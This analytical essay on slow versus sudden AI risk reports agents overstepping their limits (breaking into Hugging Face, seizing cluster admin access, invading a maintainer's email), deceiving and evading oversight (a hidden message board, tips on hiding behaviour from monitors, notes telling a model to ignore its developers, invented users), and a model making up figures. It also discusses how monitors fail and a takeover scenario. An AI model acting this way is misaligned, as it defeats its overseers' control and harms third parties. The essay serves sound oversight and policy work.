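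The observatory's figures are only partly reliable. Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for evidence in ordinary use because laboratory tests can be contrived, and their examples do answer that objection. But each incident was counted because a model rated scheming, or something like it, as more plausible than a mundane mistake. The researchers concede that incompetence may better explain several of the most harmful cases. In one, a coding agent told to clear a cache deleted everything on the user's drive, including years of photographs. The loss was real whatever the cause, but it isn't evidence that agents are becoming more deceitful. METR's grades for deception have a similar weakness, though its records of agents exceeding their permissions have less of it.

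### What is missing

The most relevant number for a theory of gradual build-up would be how many traces of odd behaviour still exist, such as forgotten accounts, altered settings and stored files, but none of these counts provides it. The observatory records new incidents but does not check whether anyone cleaned up afterwards. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. If so, even a careful inventory of these traces would be incomplete.

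The most important missing figure is the total number of tasks that agents carry out. Suppose the 300 incidents recorded in July were 1% of the total, so that 30,000 occurred. If agents did 30 million tasks that month, one task in 1,000 led to an incident, and somebody who gave an agent ten tasks a day would see an incident about every three months. If agents did 30 billion tasks, the rate was one in a million, and the same person would wait more than 250 years on average to see one.

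AI companies bill customers for their agents' work and keep records of much of it, so they could publish the number of tasks alongside the number of incidents. Separating tasks by what the agent could access would help, since an agent that can only read files has fewer ways to cause trouble than one that controls a server. Without these figures, a rise in incidents is hard to interpret, because incidents could double even while agents behaved better if people gave them more than twice as much to do.

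## What would catch a slow build-up in time?

Comparing a running total with a fixed standard can reveal in days a slow rise that an alarm for single events would miss for months. But the people who saw agents misbehave in 2026 noticed something odd without needing statistics. Catching a build-up in time therefore also depends on who has to report a warning sign, who has to listen, and what happens while nobody is sure whether there is a problem.

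### Why most alarms are false

Detectors that check agents' actions one at a time run into trouble because worrying actions are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one action in 10,000 is worrying, and that a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million actions:

- 100 are worrying, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

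Fewer than one in 100 of these alerts is real. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take about 1,680 hours, which is most of a working year for one person. For half the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless action in 11,000.

A second detector removes many false alerts if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If it were as accurate as the first, it would pass on 81 real alerts and about 100 false ones. But two detectors built on the same model probably share many mistakes, in which case the second removes far fewer false alerts.

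OpenAI now uses a chain of this kind. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, classifiers pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page staff. The system also reads the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's customer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. It says a flag means only that someone should review what the agent did.

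A detector also can't catch what it doesn't monitor. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company was already monitoring the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not the hacking tests that led to the break-in.

Even a detector that judged every action correctly could miss a gradual build-up. The customer guide gives sensitive data transfers and destructive changes as examples of what the monitoring is for, and a note on a neglected wiki is neither of these.

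### Adding up small excesses

Counting odd events avoids this problem if the alarm is designed to detect slow change. Suppose a company records an average of 10 odd events a day, with a standard deviation of 3, so about two-thirds of days fall between 7 and 13. It sets an alarm at 20. The average then rises to 13. If the counts follow a bell curve and each day is independent of the last, the alarm will sound on only about one day in 100. On average, the company would wait more than three months for the alarm, and about 300 extra odd events would occur in that time.

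Factories have used a better method since the 1950s to tell when a machine is drifting out of adjustment. The cumulative sum adds up each day's excess over a reference value, here 11.5, which is midway between the old average and the new one. It never falls below zero:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 11.5)

Here *x*ₜ is the day's count and *S*ₜ is the running total. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 15. While the average count is 10, a typical day lowers the total by 1.5, so it stays near zero. Once the average count is 13, a typical day adds 1.5, and the total reaches 15 in about ten days.

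| Day | Odd events | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 13 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 14 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 12 | 11.0 |
| 9 | 15 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 12 | 15.0 (alarm) |

No day in the table would have worried anyone, since even the highest count is well within the usual range. On the same assumptions, the running total would raise a false alarm about once every two and a half years. A simple alarm with the same false-alarm rate would have a threshold of about 19 events and would still take about seven weeks on average to detect the rise.

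The cumulative sum does worse with sudden bursts. A single day with 25 events sets off the simple alarm immediately but adds only 13.5 to the running total. A company worried about both slow build-ups and sudden bursts should run both alarms, which takes almost no extra work once it has the counts.

Getting good counts is harder. Odd events often cluster, as when one faulty update affects many agents on the same day, and clusters cause more false alarms than the calculation suggests. The method also depends on people continuing to record oddities after they get used to them.

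### A standard that moves

Many monitoring systems compare today's count with a recent average, so that ordinary growth doesn't keep setting them off. Suppose the count starts at 10 and rises by 0.05 a day. The average of the previous 30 days is roughly the count from 15 days ago, so today's count is only about 0.8 higher. After 200 days the count has doubled, but the gap is still about 0.8, which is too small to see among daily swings of 3.

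A cumulative sum measured against the same moving average would also fail, because it ignores the first 1.5 events of each day's excess. Measured against the fixed value of 11.5, it would trigger an alarm within about two months, while the average was still below 13. Moving averages have the same flaw as people's shifting baselines, but it is easier to correct in software because the old numbers are still on file.

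A fixed standard goes out of date as agents do more work, but counting events per thousand tasks would correct for that. A company will sometimes have good reason to reset the standard. It can do so openly by having a named person approve the change and keeping the original standard on the chart. NASA engineers carefully reviewed each new kind of O-ring damage, but a chart like that would have shown them how far they had moved from the first design.

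A single total for all events can also hide a change. At OpenAI, the overall rate hid a rise in serious communication between agents. Separate totals for mild and serious events would have shown it.

None of this would have made much difference on DseWiki. Agents added pages so much faster than people ever had that even the simplest alarm would have gone off, and the moderator noticed without one.

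### What companies have to report

The EU AI Act requires companies such as OpenAI to report a "serious incident" to the authorities, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires them to report a "critical safety incident". In September 2026 OpenAI added a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users intend. ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) lists the kinds of behaviour the scheme covers, and Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) gives its deadlines.

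| Rule | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU: "serious incident" | A death or serious harm to health; "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under the EU's code of practice |
| California: "critical safety incident" | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls and so shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
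| OpenAI's framework | New ways for a model to act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight | 6 or 12 business days, and longer for complex cases |

Neither of the two OpenAI cases clearly met either legal definition before July. Nobody had died, and no power grid or hospital had failed. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, also gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Agents took over OpenAI's internal server on 26 June, which might have qualified. But the five days start when a company learns of the breach, and OpenAI's responders didn't find the takeover until 5 July. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki incident falls between the code's categories because it isn't clearly a security breach or a serious harm.

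California's clause on deception comes closest to catching a slow build-up in time. Fortune reports that the agents on DseWiki exchanged tips on hiding their behaviour from human monitors, which sounds like deceiving a developer. But a company could easily have argued in June that agents swapping answers to census questions did not make a catastrophe materially more likely, and most people would probably have agreed.

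The definition of catastrophe is another obstacle to reporting a slow build-up. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with both laws, describes severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage "arising from a single incident". A thousand separate incidents that each caused $2 million in damage would add up to $2 billion, but none of them would meet that definition.

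High legal thresholds for reporting are defensible, because a regulator that received every oddity would face as many false alarms as the detector and would probably stop reading the reports. But a regulator that hears only about deaths and disasters will learn of a build-up only after it has caused that kind of harm.

### OpenAI's voluntary scheme

OpenAI's framework depends much more on what the model did than on how much harm followed, so it suits gradual risk better. It would almost certainly have covered both cases. One of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed when it announced the framework was the use of its internal server as a message board. The others were mostly things that people dismiss as minor. Agents uploaded files to public websites without asking, in one case just to obtain a citation. One model made up earnings figures that it couldn't find. In the most unsettling incident,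 a model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found these instructions in 27 summaries.

Someone at OpenAI saw the message board around 26 May. If that person had flagged it that day and the case had needed no further work, the six-day deadline would have produced a public report by 3 June, and the twelve-day deadline by 11 June. Even the later date was a month before agents broke into Hugging Face, and agents were still filling DseWiki with pages at the time. The moderator, or someone who knew the site, might then have read about agents leaving one another messages.

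But that process starts with somebody flagging the sighting, and OpenAI already had a safety-incident plan that listed staff reports as one way to find incidents. The new scheme says more clearly that any employee may flag a case. Staff who think the company is wrong to keep something private can appeal to senior leaders, although those leaders may be the ones who want it kept private.

The scheme may also give the latest warnings in cases that affect outsiders, the people most likely to benefit from early ones. Fried and Sabin report that complex cases involving third parties generally go on the slowest track, for which OpenAI gave no fixed number of days. Both the wiki and Hugging Face belonged to third parties. Waiting can be justified, for example to give a victim time to repair a flaw before attackers hear of it, and OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice first.

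ABC News quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who calls the scheme a step in the right direction but notes that it is internal and voluntary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR proposes that companies log incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst. Those researchers would need to run the models, interview staff and search training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. This could take months, so METR also suggests quicker, narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts. A complete log would supply the counts for a running total, and only a few incidents would need a full investigation.

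### How pilots report near misses

Aviation has long collected reports of events that did no harm. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington in bad weather descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

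The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 to fill that gap. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing anything. The Federal Aviation Administration, which has that power, agrees not to use the reports against them. Someone who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. The system now receives more than 100,000 reports a year.

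Protecting people from blame clearly leads them to report more. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes without fear of punishment, and their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Most of the increase came from controllers' greater willingness to report, not from more danger in the air. Anyone who introduces a similar system for AI agents should expect reported incidents to jump, and should not take this as a sign that agents are getting worse.

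It is much harder to show that the reports prevent crashes. The risk of dying on a US airline flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but aircraft, training and cockpit warnings also improved in those years, and nobody can say how much of the drop was due to reporting.

Reports can also pile up without anyone acting on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched existing records and found 15,214 cases in just over three years in which a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within about a nautical mile of each other, with less than 400 feet between their altitudes. In 85 of these they had been dangerously close. Nobody had added up the cases and treated the total as a warning. A running total that someone was required to respond to might have helped more than collecting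 more reports.

An important choice for AI is whom to protect. The American system protects pilots who admit mistakes, while leaving other ways to hold an airline responsible. An AI equivalent should protect an engineer who reports a strange message board, but not a company that read the report and did nothing.

### Looking for invaders before they spread

Near-miss reporting relies on people recognising what they have seen. Programmes against invasive species can't always rely on that, so some of them actively search for the species.

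The seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* shows how much early recognition can matter. In 1984 a biologist noticed about a square metre of it on the seabed below the Oceanographic Museum in Monaco. Scientists argued for years about where it came from and whether it was harmful, and by 2000 it had spread over more than 100 square kilometres of the Mediterranean. In June of that year, divers checking on eelgrass in a lagoon near San Diego found the same seaweed. American authorities had already listed it as a noxious weed because of the Mediterranean invasion. Treatment with tarpaulins and chlorine began 17 days later, and officials declared the seaweed eradicated in 2006 after spending about $7 million.

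A sheltered lagoon is easier to treat than an open coast, so speed doesn't explain all of the difference. But the Californian divers, like the wiki moderator, were looking for something else, and it helped them that other people had already described the problem. This is probably the best argument for promptly publishing reports of minor AI incidents.

New Zealand keeps nearly 8,000 baited traps for fruit flies around ports, airports and towns. In February 2015, one of them caught a single Queensland fruit fly in Auckland. Officials restricted the movement of fruit, searched the area and found a small breeding population, which they declared eradicated before the end of the year. The traps work because the country has no such flies, so one fly justifies a large response.

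A detector for AI agents can avoid most false alarms in the same way, by watching something that no legitimate task would touch, such as a fake password left in a folder. OpenAI says it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. Researchers could also set up decoy wikis on the open web, although ordinary spammers would find those too. But traps catch only what somebody thought to bait them for, just as New Zealand's lures attract certain kinds of fruit fly but not beetles.

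Many programmes also ask the public to send in photographs of strange plants for a botanist to identify, so people can report something without understanding it. The wiki moderator could have used a service like that. California's law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, but a moderator would first have to suspect that the spam was a critical safety incident, and hardly anyone would have suspected that in June.

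### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

OpenAI's most important change is to how it responds to alerts. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and the company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on ways to end a test automatically if nobody answers, and eventually wants the activity to be shut down without a human decision in the most serious cases.

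The rule reverses the burden of proof that NASA placed on its engineers during *Columbia*'s last flight, so uncertainty counts in favour of stopping. It should also help with the bystander problem, because the time limit expires even if everyone is waiting for someone else to speak.

It is less clear that the rule would have stopped the test on 27 June. Staff investigated the port sweep that day and correctly traced it to agents in the hacking test. The sweep was real, so by that standard they should have paused. But they could also have dismissed the alert as false within minutes, because a hacking test is supposed to involve hacking. The rule needs to specify whether an alert is false only when nothing happened, or also when staff consider what happened acceptable. Under the second definition, staff could make the same decision as before.

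Whether an alert counts as severe matters just as much. OpenAI is writing a list of triggers that includes attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents in separate runs. A message board should therefore now qualify, even if each message is trivial. Minor oddities of other kinds might never cause anyone to be paged, however many there were. One remedy would be to raise a severe alert when the running total crosses its limit, with the same half-hour rule.

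People also need to judge whether a pause is worth its cost. In the false-alarm example, about one alert in 112 was real, so pausing on every alert would make sense if the harm avoided in each real case cost more than 112 times as much as a pause. If a pause wastes $10,000 of computing time, that harm would have to exceed about $1.1 million. A break-in at another company could easily cost more than that, but a few junk pages on a wiki would not.

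### What vigilance costs

Monitoring at this level is expensive. The Next Web reports that OpenAI puts the cost at "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", or about one dollar for every five spent on running the agents. A rich company can absorb that, but a smaller one that competes on price will be tempted to skip the monitoring.

Interruptions have drawbacks too. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI made the first version of its controls deliberately conservative and has since adjusted them to interrupt work less often. Starting strict is sensible because loosening a strict rule is safer than discovering that a lax one has failed. But a standard can also loosen gradually this way, with a good reason for each step. OpenAI said it had not seen any agent seriously circumvent the safeguards in the several weeks since it resumed limited internal use, but such a short period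 is weak evidence that a rare failure won't happen.

The experiments on feedback and false alarms suggest that too many alerts wear people down. With 10,089 alerts for every 90 real ones, a conscientious person who checked a hundred in a row would find nothing about 40% of the time, and would then probably spend less than ten minutes on the next one. Managers can reduce this fatigue by occasionally planting test cases, so that careful checking is sometimes rewarded. They can also send fewer alerts, but then some real problems will get through.

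Privacy limits how closely anyone can monitor agents. An agent that manages someone's email leaves records full of that person's correspondence, and much of it also appears in the reasoning that a monitor reads. Companies may need to pool information because no single company or website sees the whole pattern, but pooling makes the privacy problem worse. Sharing only counts of odd events would reveal little about customers. But counts alone can mislead, as the record of Wikipedia's bots showed, so investigators will sometimes need the underlying text. In aviation, an independent body reads everything and removes the names. This would probably work for agents too, although email is harder to anonymise than a pilot's account of a bad landing.

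Blame discourages companies as well as individuals from reporting incidents. Most of the public incidents in METR's catalogue came from Anthropic, which makes Anthropic look worse than competitors that published nothing. OpenAI's six disclosures brought headlines about its failures. A voluntary scheme therefore puts whoever joins first at a disadvantage. Requiring every large developer to report the same kinds of behaviour, along with the number of tasks its agents performed, would remove most of that disadvantage and let outsiders keep the running total themselves.

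## Is slow accumulation a greater danger than sudden catastrophe?

Money and attention spent on slowly accumulating harms cannot go towards preventing a sudden disaster, so it matters which danger is greater. Nobody can measure either directly. The answer depends mainly on how much of the slow damage people could undo and how soon AI becomes capable of overpowering them. Sudden catastrophe is probably the greater danger for now if AI reaches that point within a few years, as some well-placed researchers fear. If it takes decades, small irreversible losses have much longer to add up.

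### Why the slow danger might be worse

The best argument for worrying more about slow accumulation is that defences against it are weaker. People prepare for threats they can picture, so predictions that AI will seize power make headlines, and companies test their models for signs of it. The reporting laws cover deaths and disasters, but hardly anyone is responsible for tracking small oddities. A lesser danger that nobody defends against could eventually do more damage than a greater one that many people are trying to stop.

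But sudden threats do not always attract good defences. The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of COVID in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Biosecurity experts had long warned that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic, and after COVID nobody could rule out that one had. Yet in August 2025, research that makes viruses more dangerous was continuing largely unrestricted around the world.

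People also notice slow threats when they expect to be affected themselves. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reported that the share of workers with this fear had risen seven percentage points in a year, to 27%. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that concern about AI's effect on the environment also grew over a year. A stray note on a server affects hardly anyone, though, so the argument about defences applies better to odd agent behaviour than to lost jobs.

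### Why a sudden catastrophe might be worse

Slow harms give people time to notice, argue and make repairs, while a very capable system could act before anyone responded. Christiano has made the most prominent recent version of this argument, and his 2019 post is also one of the main sources for the slow view. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee, but says he is speaking as a private citizen.

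In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be as hard for any one person to stop as the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview a week later, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers did not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These estimates are consistent, since a 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year if the risk stays constant.

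Christiano's main reason is speed. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he described AI going from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. Companies and governments would have to slow down during those months, and he thinks their means of doing so may already be too weak. Poor security makes slowing down harder, because a rival could steal a paused company's models and carry on with them. Tests may not give much warning either, since AI systems can recognise that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

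These figures are one expert's judgements, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. They also depend heavily on how soon superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) arrives. Christiano puts the chance of this happening within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his figures imply that superintelligence has at least a 30% chance of leading to one. Someone who accepted that 30% but put the chance of superintelligence within a year at 1% would get a yearly takeover risk of only 0.3%.

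The argument that slow harms leave time for correction assumes that people notice them. Christiano described a Claude agent that posted malicious code on a public software site during a safety test. When the project's human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence, invented a second user to argue for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email.

AI monitors can also be too forgiving. One of the AI agents that helped analyse the Hugging Face break-in suggested that another had overstated its concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board". Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that the board was the agents' own unauthorised message board.

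A sudden takeover might not be obvious either. Christiano expects that a capable AI could play governments, companies and the public off against one another, so that ordinary people could not tell whether the AI or the government was causing the trouble. People could then explain away even a fast catastrophe as it happened.

### Two stages of one process

Slow and sudden dangers could also be stages of the same process, in which people tolerate small oddities until something much worse happens. OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits this pattern. Notes about missing files grew into a message board, training rewarded the habit, and agents then broke into another company in less than a day.

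Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks the process could go much further. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports Cotra's impression that the break-in went more than halfway towards a complete AI takeover. In Cotra's scenario, agents first keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They then recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the monitoring that might expose them, so each step makes the next one easier. Cotra expected leading agents to be able to set up such an operation within about six months.

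OpenAI's agents may have come close to that. Between 13 and 19 July they gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and public reports contain little about what they did with it. Patel points out that they could have set up something lasting there, although he doubts they did.

"More than halfway" is hard to interpret because Cotra was judging how well the agents cooperated, how ambitious they were and how much they deceived people, and nobody knows how much further any of these would have to go. This kind of story is also much easier to tell in hindsight. Someone who starts from a disaster can nearly always find an earlier oddity that people tolerated, but Wikipedia's bots undid one another's edits for years and nothing dramatic followed.

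A sudden catastrophe could also come from a system with a clean record. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that when an AI misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without working out exactly what went wrong. If small oddities and a later catastrophe have the same cause, this retraining may remove the warning signs without fixing the cause.

### How much people could undo

Suppose that slow accumulation carries a 3% chance each year of a loss that nobody can reverse, and that a sudden catastrophe has a single 10% chance of happening. All the inputs here are invented. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one irreversible slow loss is:

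1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

On these numbers, the slow danger is far more likely to occur. If people got better at correcting slow harms and halved the yearly figure, the total would still be about 26%, well above 10%.

| Yearly chance of irreversible loss | Chance over 20 years |
|---|---|
| 3% | 46% |
| 1.5% | 26% |
| 3% at first, halving every five years | 25% |
| 0.5% | just under 10% |

People would have to prevent more than four-fifths of the irreversible losses to bring the slow danger down to the level of the sudden one. The long-run danger also depends on whether they keep getting better at prevention. At a constant 1.5% a year, the cumulative chance passes 50% after 46 years and keeps rising. If the yearly chance halves every five years, the cumulative chance never exceeds about 26%.

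The comparison understates the sudden danger because it counts the slow risk over 20 years but Christiano's 10% risk over only one. If that 10% risk recurred every year, its cumulative probability would reach 88% over 20 years. Even if the sudden risk applied only to the next year, the slow risk would take about three and a half years to reach the same cumulative probability.

The 3% figure also depends on an unstated assumption about repair. It could represent a 30% yearly chance of serious harm, with one in ten harms being irreversible. If people could undo 99 in every 100, the yearly chance of irreversible loss would be 0.3%, and the 20-year total would be about 6%. The clean-up of DseWiki took about five weeks, which supports the more optimistic figure for junk on websites. It provides little evidence about agents that have changed the software behind a power grid, or about a society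 that can no longer manage without AI.

The two kinds of loss may also differ in severity. Christiano thinks a takeover could kill many people, and would end human self-determination even if it did not. With the numbers above, the slow danger matters as much overall only if an irreversible slow loss is at least a fifth as bad as the sudden catastrophe. Once correction has halved the yearly chance, the slow loss would have to be nearly two-fifths as bad. Permanently losing control over important institutions could easily be that bad, but a web full of material that agents left behind almost certainly would not be.

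### Would a smaller incident warn people in time?

A warning shot could reduce either danger, but Yudkowsky and Soares advise against relying on one. They argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that gives people a chance to stop it, so any warning shot will almost certainly come from a weaker AI. People may then learn the wrong lesson. After a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus, for example, companies might say they need to build better AI quickly to defend against pandemics. Early signs may also be mild because, as they note, an AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet.

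Yudkowsky and Soares add that people can learn from an accident only if they understand the system well enough to find the cause. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers identified the probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI companies are nowhere near being able to do this. OpenAI's investigation is a partial counterexample, because it linked the break-in to impossible tasks and training that rewarded improvised cooperation. But Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said after the outside report that no company had a robust solution.

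Even a clear sign might not help if people are used to dismissing similar ones. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the same supplement, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares think he was probably wrong, but they argue that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm first, while the technology is still too weak to justify it. Others correctly dismiss the concern, then keep dismissing it as the technology improves. Albergotti expects something similar to happen to the Hugging Face break-in, which he guesses will seem "quaint" within a year.

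The Lemoine effect is hard to test, because its supporters could call any successful alarm an exception. Polls provide a rough check. In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. By late 2024 the figure was 36%, as MarketingProfs reported. If the early alarm had permanently stopped people from responding to later ones, concern should have stayed low, but YouGov found it rising again during 2025. By September 2026 it had reached 61% among liberals, up from 42% in 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives it was 44%, almost the same as in 2023. So alarm can fade and then return, at least among some people.

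### What happened in late 2026

After the autumn of 2026, it is hard to maintain that AI risks never raise alarm. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, a former colleague, a senior safety researcher, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes how the news spread around the world. Companies made voluntary commitments, including OpenAI's scheme for reporting misalignment. Members of Congress proposed bills, though none had become law by early December. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" until rules were in place.

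The slow build-up does not seem to have caused this reaction by itself. The pages on DseWiki attracted no public attention until the Hugging Face break-in prompted researchers to look for such activity. But the visible break-in was not enough by itself either. Hugging Face announced it in mid-July, and the strongest public reaction came in September, after OpenAI and the outside investigators had published their reports. Platformer describes alarmed messages spreading on social media within hours of the outside report, and people inside the companies then spoke out.

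Many insiders were already worried. In July, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies, including the head of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown. So the most plausible explanation is that the break-in gave people a concrete event to discuss, the reports made it more frightening, and the insiders' warnings brought it to a much wider public.

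Polls from the time fit this account. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) places its poll after warnings from industry figures, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* makes a similar connection. But the timing alone cannot confirm the account, because people may have had other reasons to worry.

The rise in concern is also hard to measure, because pollsters asked different questions. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a survey from around the start of June in which 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can be concerned about something they consider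 unlikely, so the gap between these figures does not measure a rise in concern. In October 2025, a differently worded YouGov survey had already found that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity.

Poll questions repeated over time are more informative. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The autumn warnings may therefore have made people more worried about catastrophe without much changing what they expected from AI day to day.

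No survey seems to have asked about AI and extinction in September and again in November, so it is unclear whether the concern lasted. General opinion was still negative in mid-November, when Roser (2026) reviewed five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In one, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

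But AI did not become most voters' main concern; people can fear it and still care more about a medical bill due this month. In Jain's survey, conducted before the surge, only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in late October. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported another survey that put living costs well ahead of AI.

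### The cost of treating every oddity as a threat

Treating every small oddity as a threat quickly becomes unworkable, even though such oddities might add up to a disaster. Platformer reports that in a recent study of hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. A company that stopped work whenever this happened would find it hard to test anything, including its safeguards.

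Frequent alarms also make later ones less credible, which is the practical lesson of the Lemoine effect. Even a careful warning can do this. If Christiano's 10% is right, there is a 90% chance that the next year will pass without a takeover, and many people will then conclude that he was wrong, even though one uneventful year is only weak evidence against his estimate. Someone who initially thought estimates of 10% and 1% were equally likely to be right should, after that year, still give the 10% estimate a probability of about 48%.

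Focusing on strange behaviour by agents could also draw attention away from people who misuse AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more worried about misuse by humans and 33% about autonomous agents. The poll does not show which danger is greater, but a government with a small AI safety staff has to divide their time between the two.

The public seems willing to accept somewhat slower AI development. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. However, supporting a slowdown in a survey is easy, and these answers may change if slower progress delays a new medicine or puts people out of work.

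A sensible compromise is to record every oddity but issue public warnings only for the few that would change what people should do. Logging an oddity takes seconds and doesn't cause alarm. If the entries later form a pattern, investigators can cite the whole record, which is much more persuasive than a series of separate warnings.

### What would favour one view over another

| Observation | What it would favour |
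|---|---|
| Traces of odd behaviour keep growing relative to the number of tasks, and people find some that they cannot remove | Slow accumulation |
| Clean-up stays cheap as agents become more common, and no serious harm follows | Less concern about slow accumulation |
| AI goes from moderate effects to superhuman ability within months | Sudden catastrophe |
| A system with no record of odd behaviour escapes control | Sudden catastrophe, and not stages of one process |
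| Serious incidents follow tolerated oddities more often than they occur elsewhere | Stages of one process |
| The next break-in does more damage than the one at Hugging Face but attracts less attention | The Lemoine effect |

To test whether slow accumulation and sudden catastrophe are stages of one process, investigators would have to compare companies that had a disaster with companies that tolerated similar odd behavior from their AI agents and had no serious incident. Agents do odd things all the time, so investigators who studied only disasters would find odd behavior before every one, whether or not it contributed.

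Evidence about slow accumulation can build up over years, while the clearest evidence for a sudden takeover would be the takeover itself. If people looked carefully for traces of slow accumulation for a few years and found none, that would be more reassuring about slow accumulation than about a sudden catastrophe. But it would be weak evidence about the risk in the following year if AI had become much more capable in the meantime.
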